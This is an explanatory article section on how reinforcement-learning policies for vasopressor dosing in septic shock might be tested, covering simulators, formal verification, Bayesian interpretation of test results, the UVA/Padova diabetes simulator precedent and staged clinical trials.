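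Patients in intensive care receive several treatments at once, and sedatives such as propofol lower blood pressure. Most of the drug models in Parvinian and colleagues' review of automatic anaesthesia covered a single drug and ignored interactions. Two automatic devices may even work against each other in ways that testing each one alone would not reveal. If one deepens the sedation and blood pressure falls, the other adds vasopressor to raise it, and neither has any information about the cause.

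Staff behavior is the hardest part to simulate. In Glucontrol, nurses took about half the glucose readings that the intensive protocol required and nearly two thirds of those that the conventional one required. Compliance for individual patients ranged from 20% to 100%, and the trial ended early because there were so many unintended protocol violations. When Chase and colleagues simulated perfect compliance with the intensive protocol, the virtual patients received 2.5 units of insulin an hour, 80% more than the real patients.

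Departures from a protocol can protect patients or harm them. A nurse who refuses a dangerous dose prevents an error that the simulation would count as a failure. A nurse who skips a reading at night may leave falling glucose or blood pressure untreated for hours, a delay that would never appear in a simulation with perfect compliance. These benefits and harms do not cancel out, because they affect different patients.

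Researchers can use virtual patients to test the effects of such lapses deliberately. Chase and colleagues' 2018 review describes glucose-control simulations that included late readings, sensor errors and dosing errors. For a vasopressor policy, a team could measure how often staff at the intended hospital respond late to an alarm or decline a recommended dose, then rerun the simulated trial with lapses at those rates. It should also run a version with twice as many lapses, because they will be more frequent than average on a busy night shift.

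## Deciding whether a policy may go on to patients

If a policy passes the written limits in a simulated trial, the team can justify moving it to the next test, for the kinds of patient and range of doses they simulated, but not using it on a ward. The results can also improve the next test, for instance by showing which patients to leave out or how often staff should take measurements. If the policy fails, the team has good reason to hold back that version until they know why.

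### No deaths in 1,000 virtual patients

If a policy treats 1,000 virtual patients and none of them dies, the death rate in the simulator is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At any higher death rate *p*, the chance of seeing no deaths, (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, would be less than 5%. For any number *n* of patients without an event, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

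That limit covers sampling error, the chance variation in which virtual patients the program drew, but not model error. If there is a one-in-20 chance that the simulator lacks some effect of the drug that would kill 2% of real patients, that possibility adds 0.1 percentage points to the expected death rate. Running a million virtual patients would cut the sampling limit from 0.3% to 0.0003% but would not reduce the 0.1 points.

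In septic shock, a run with no deaths would count against the simulator, because more than 40% of real patients die in hospital. The rule of three is more useful for events that should never happen, such as a jump from no norepinephrine to the maximum dose.

### An exact guarantee about a table

Formal verification removes sampling error altogether, because it calculates a policy's results instead of sampling them. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied it to ICU-Sepsis, the benchmark table of 716 patient states. The software starts from the states in which patients arrive, looks up the policy's dose for each one, adds every state that can follow, and repeats until no new states appear. It then solves one equation for each state:

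$$v(s)=\sum_{s'}T\big(s'\mid s,\pi(s)\big)\,v(s')$$

Here *v*(*s*) is the probability of survival from state *s*, *π*(*s*) is the policy's dose and *T* is the table's probability of moving to state *s′*. Survival has the value 1 and death has the value 0.

In this table, 87.51% of patients survive under the best possible policy and 63.3% under the worst. Gross trained a neural network to imitate the best policy, refined it with RL, and verified that it also reaches 87.51%. Further testing in ICU-Sepsis could not improve on that figure or cast doubt on it.

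The guarantee covers little, because even a policy designed to kill as many patients as possible would leave 63.3% of them alive in ICU-Sepsis. On a ward, fewer would very probably survive a policy that withheld vasopressors from everyone in shock and gave the maximum dose to everyone else. ICU-Sepsis cannot reproduce this because it replaces the effects of rarely used doses with the average effect of common ones.

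Gross also found that the policy relied heavily on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, a fault the survival figure did not show. When the software removed the policy's inputs one at a time, survival fell most without this one, and a second method ranked it most important in 93.4% of states. The policy may have learned only to continue or adjust the last dose. That works in ICU-Sepsis, where past doses and present illness are correlated, but it could fail in a hospital whose emergency department gives more fluid to everyone. Gross warns against using the results to guide treatment.

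Verification is better at finding faults in a policy than at showing that it is safe. It can calculate the exact probability that a policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, and a high figure would be worth investigating even if it came from a crude table.

### How far a pass should change anyone's mind

Suppose that half of the policies entering a simulation are safe, and that safe policies pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 40% of the time. Out of 200 policies, 90 of the 100 safe ones and 40 of the 100 unsafe ones would pass. A policy that passes therefore has a 69% chance of being safe (90 in 130). Of the 70 policies that fail, 10 (14%) would be safe.

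The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsafe})}$$

The last fraction is 90/40, or 2.25, in this example. If only 10% of unsafe policies passed, it would be 9.

| Chance of safety before the test | Unsafe policies that pass | Chance of safety after a pass | Chance of safety after a failure |
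|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 69% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 36% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

In the third row, a policy that has passed is still more likely to be unsafe than safe. The starting probability that a policy is safe is a judgement, and it should be higher for a small change to the written guideline than for a policy that favours doses doctors avoid.

The share of safe policies that pass is fairly easy to estimate, because a team can run established treatments through the simulator. The share of unsafe policies that pass is harder to estimate. A team can't just assume it is 10%, but has to run treatments known to harm patients and count how many pass. The TWICE record model's forecasts did not show the harm in any of its four tests with an opposite treatment. If a simulator passes unsafe policies as often as safe ones, the ratio of the two shares is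 1, and a pass doesn't change the odds that a policy is safe.

Trials in septic shock supply a few harmful treatments for such a check, including 546C88 and the high blood pressure target in older patients, but a few are not enough. If a simulator catches ten harmful treatments out of ten, the share it lets through could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that this share is at most 10%, it would have to catch 29 out of 29. A team could reach 29 by adding deliberately bad policies, such as one that stops norepinephrine at a pressure of 45 mmHg. But these are easier to catch than a subtle fault in a trained policy, so they make the simulator seem better at catching harmful policies than it is.

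The figure also depends on what the developers do. If they try five unsafe versions of a policy, each with an independent 40% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass. Training the policy in the simulator later used to test it also raises the figure.

Adding a second simulator helps if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If a policy has a 50% chance of being safe before testing, and each simulator passes 90% of safe policies and 40% of unsafe ones, passing one simulator raises the chance that the policy is safe to 69%. If the simulators' errors are independent, 81% of safe policies and 16% of unsafe ones pass both, so passing both raises the chance to 84%. If the simulators pass the same policies, the chance stays at 69%.

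### When a failure is the simulator's fault

A safe policy can fail in simulation because the simulator lacks a protective reflex, contains impossible virtual patients or assumes that nurses give doses they would refuse.

The team should therefore run usual care on the same virtual patients. If usual care breaks the same limits as the new policy in those patients, the team learns little about the new policy, because either no treatment could keep those patients within the limits or the simulator makes patients do worse than they really would. If only the new policy fails, the team can go through the failed runs one by one, find the equation that caused each failure and check it against measurements.

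Some failures count against a policy even if the simulator is poor. For example, a policy that raises the vasopressor dose from zero to the maximum because a patient's blood pressure fell by 1 mmHg is dangerous no matter how the simulated patient responds.

Developers have a motive to blame the simulator when their policy fails, so any decision to overrule a failure should be based on data unrelated to the policy. After correcting the simulator, the team should rerun the treatments known to be harmful, in case the correction has made the test too lenient. Wrongly rejecting a good policy also harms patients, who never get the better treatment, though this harm is much harder to see than a death in a trial.

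### Simulation compared with animal tests

Simulation is cheap and quick, and it harms no patients. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, describes a simulator that runs 24 hours of automatic insulin treatment in under two seconds. Researchers can repeat a run with only one thing changed, and can produce rare emergencies on demand. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists sensor dropouts, large calibration errors and communication failures among the events that researchers can simulate but would struggle, for practical or ethical reasons, to arrange in a clinical study.

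The usual first test is on animals, but animal tests have a poor record in sepsis, as the anti-TNF antibodies showed. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that animal studies of drugs' effects on the heart do not always carry over to people either.

An animal's body, however, contains mechanisms that no modeller has thought of. A pig has lung vessels even if researchers forget to include them in a model, so it could have shown the rise in lung pressure that 546C88 caused. Animal experiments also use a real pump, tubing and sensor.

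The main danger of relying on simulation is false reassurance. A table of results from 1,000 virtual patients looks like the report of a large clinical trial, but Balmus and colleagues point out that simulated trials leave out dosing errors, other medicines and much else about real use. Errors shared between tests add to the danger, because a drug that works in mice and then in an inflammation simulator built from mouse data has passed nearly the same test twice.

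Designers of automatic blood-pressure controllers have often tested their designs in simulation and then in animals. Parvinian and colleagues describe a group that compared several norepinephrine controllers on simulated patients with different sensitivity to the drug, and used the results to justify animal studies. Another group modelled how pigs respond to phenylephrine, added disturbances such as bleeding and other drugs, and tried its controller on the model before trying it on pigs. Simulating first lets designers reject bad controllers before testing on animals, and they can then use the animal results to check the simulator.

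### The diabetes simulator that replaced animal tests

The best precedent for skipping animal trials comes from type 1 diabetes. A closed-loop insulin device, or artificial pancreas, reads a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes and sets an insulin pump. The University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator, UVA/Padova, to test the algorithms for these devices. In January 2008, the FDA accepted it in place of animal trials. According to Kovatchev, one of its developers, human trials of a control system designed entirely by simulation began three months later in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier. The University of Virginia reported that the FDA's decision cut development from several years to six months.

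The simulator has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its equations model how a meal passes through the stomach and gut, how insulin moves from under the skin into the blood, and how glucose enters and leaves the tissues. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) also describes models of the dosing of two insulin pumps and the errors of three commercial glucose sensors, so a controller does not get perfect readings.

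Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) state in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the FDA accepted the simulator for a single meal only. Users could simulate several meals, but the results would not be realistic because the virtual patients' parameters do not change. When the developers built the first version, good data on how the parameters vary together existed only for adults without diabetes. They kept that pattern of variation and shifted the averages, for example by making adolescents less sensitive to insulin.

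The first version also underestimated the main hazard. In closed-loop trials, real patients had low blood glucose much more often than the virtual ones, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). One cause was the equation for insulin, which left out the fact that insulin acts more strongly when glucose is already low. The 2013 version corrects it:

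$$U=\frac{\big[V_0+V_xX(1+r\cdot\text{risk})\big]\,G}{K+G}$$

*U* is the rate at which tissues take up glucose under the influence of insulin, *X* is the action of insulin and *G* is the glucose in the tissues. The other letters are constants. The risk term is zero when blood glucose is at or above the person's usual level, and it grows as glucose falls to 60 mg/dL (3.3 mmol/L). The developers also added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. The new version reproduced how often 24 patients had low glucose after 96 meals. This is encouraging, but the developers already knew what the old version had missed when they revised it.

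Another change in 2013 makes the simulator less suitable for safety tests. The developers now discard virtual people with implausible parameters and those whose combination of values is among the most unusual 5%. This gives a realistic typical population, but a controller is most likely to fail in unusual people.

The simulator replaced testing in animals, but Kovatchev calls simulation a prerequisite to clinical trials, not a substitute for them. Early human trials took place in the clinic, and in some of them study staff entered every glucose reading and pump command by hand. When patients had low glucose that the simulator had not predicted, someone was therefore there to treat it.

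The same conditions would be much harder to meet with a simulator for septic shock. In diabetes, the device measures the hazard itself, and the test covers a few hours in a person whose condition is otherwise fairly steady. In septic shock, blood pressure can look acceptable while the organs are short of blood, the illness changes from hour to hour, and the outcome that matters may come weeks later.

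Dangerous conditions are also harder to study in sepsis. To check how insulin acts at low glucose, researchers used data from 32 people with diabetes whose glucose they had deliberately lowered to 50 mg/dL, at 1 mg/dL a minute. No ethics committee would let a team lower the blood pressure of patients in septic shock to 45 mmHg to test a simulator. Modellers have to rely on animals or on hospital records, which are confounded, to study such low pressures.

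### From silent running to a randomised trial

After simulation, and usually animal tests, the safest next step is to run the policy on live patient data without showing staff its recommendations. This tests what simulations assume, such as that laboratory results arrive on time and in the right units. Building the data connection can be slow. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) describes the aICU project at Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, which in February 2026 was still developing its live data system for clinical testing.

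The AI Clinician has been through a version of this stage. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the official British record, calls the study a passive evaluation. Syfrah's *NCT05748301* (2023), a copy of the registry entry for the follow-up study, says that the team showed off-duty intensive-care doctors batches of patient data with names removed. The team aimed to connect the software to live records and to check its safety in current British patients. Such a study shows whether doctors find the doses reasonable, but not how the doses would affect patients.

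At the next stage, the policy gives advice and a doctor decides. In the follow-up study, XP2, the AI Clinician's team planned to run the system live on bedside computers in four London intensive-care units. Doctors would record whether each dose seemed right, too high or too low, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The last of these would help to estimate how a closed-loop version would behave. The study was due to include 64 participants between February and June 2023, excluding patients whom doctors did not expect to survive 24 hours. Nobody has updated the registry entry since February 2023, and it lists the study's status as unknown.

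A doctor who reviews a policy's recommendations protects patients only by recognising the bad ones. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, researchers gave doctors safe and unsafe recommendations in a mock intensive-care unit. A policy that improves on current care will sometimes recommend a dose the doctor would not have chosen, possibly without explanation, which the paper calls a "mysterious oracle dilemma". If 2% of recommendations are dangerous and doctors reject 80% of those, 0.4% of all recommendations are dangerous and still reach patients. If the doctors also reject 80% of the good but unfamiliar recommendations, the policy changes little. A trial in which doctors can reject recommendations tests the doctors and the policy together, so its results can't justify letting the policy control the pump on its own.

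In a small monitored trial, patients receive the policy's own doses for the first time. The team sets a maximum dose and rules for stopping, and keeps someone at the bedside who can take over. Twenty patients without a serious event are compatible with a rate of up to 14%, so a trial this small reveals only common harms. It is most useful for testing whether the simulator correctly predicts how patients respond to the policy's doses. The team should deposit its predictions of pressure and dose beforehand, and stop enrolling if they are badly wrong, because the policy passed its earlier test in the same simulator. The closed-loop insulin trials tested a simulator in this way, and revealed episodes of low glucose that were missing from it.

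Only a randomised trial can show whether patients live longer under the policy. If 40% of patients die under usual care, a trial needs about 2,900 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality to 35%.

Associations in patient records are a poor substitute for randomised trials. A study called OVISS used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to norepinephrine. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* reported that starting the drug earlier was associated with fewer deaths. No randomised trial had yet identified the best time to start it. In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* reported that earlier vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. One possible reason for the difference is that doctors who start vasopressin early also treat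 patients differently in other ways.

By late 2026, most of the AI tools for sepsis that had reached many patients were alarms. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes TREWS, a warning system studied across more than 590,000 hospital visits. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on its alerts within three hours than when they did not, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. A rival system from the records company Epic detected only a third of sepsis cases in an independent check, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

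Another tool was tested in a randomised trial with 66 physicians and 301 patients, according to Clinical Trials Arena. It is a language model that gives doctors feedback on how well they follow the existing sepsis protocol, so it does not choose doses itself.

Policies that choose doses are further behind. *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026), which predicts the best fluid strategy for each patient, was still in the record-analysis stage in May. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from the same month, argues that such tools need prospective tests with safety endpoints before they guide fluids or vasopressors, and recommends keeping a clinician in charge. No randomised trial of an RL dosing policy for sepsis appears to have reported results by December 2026.
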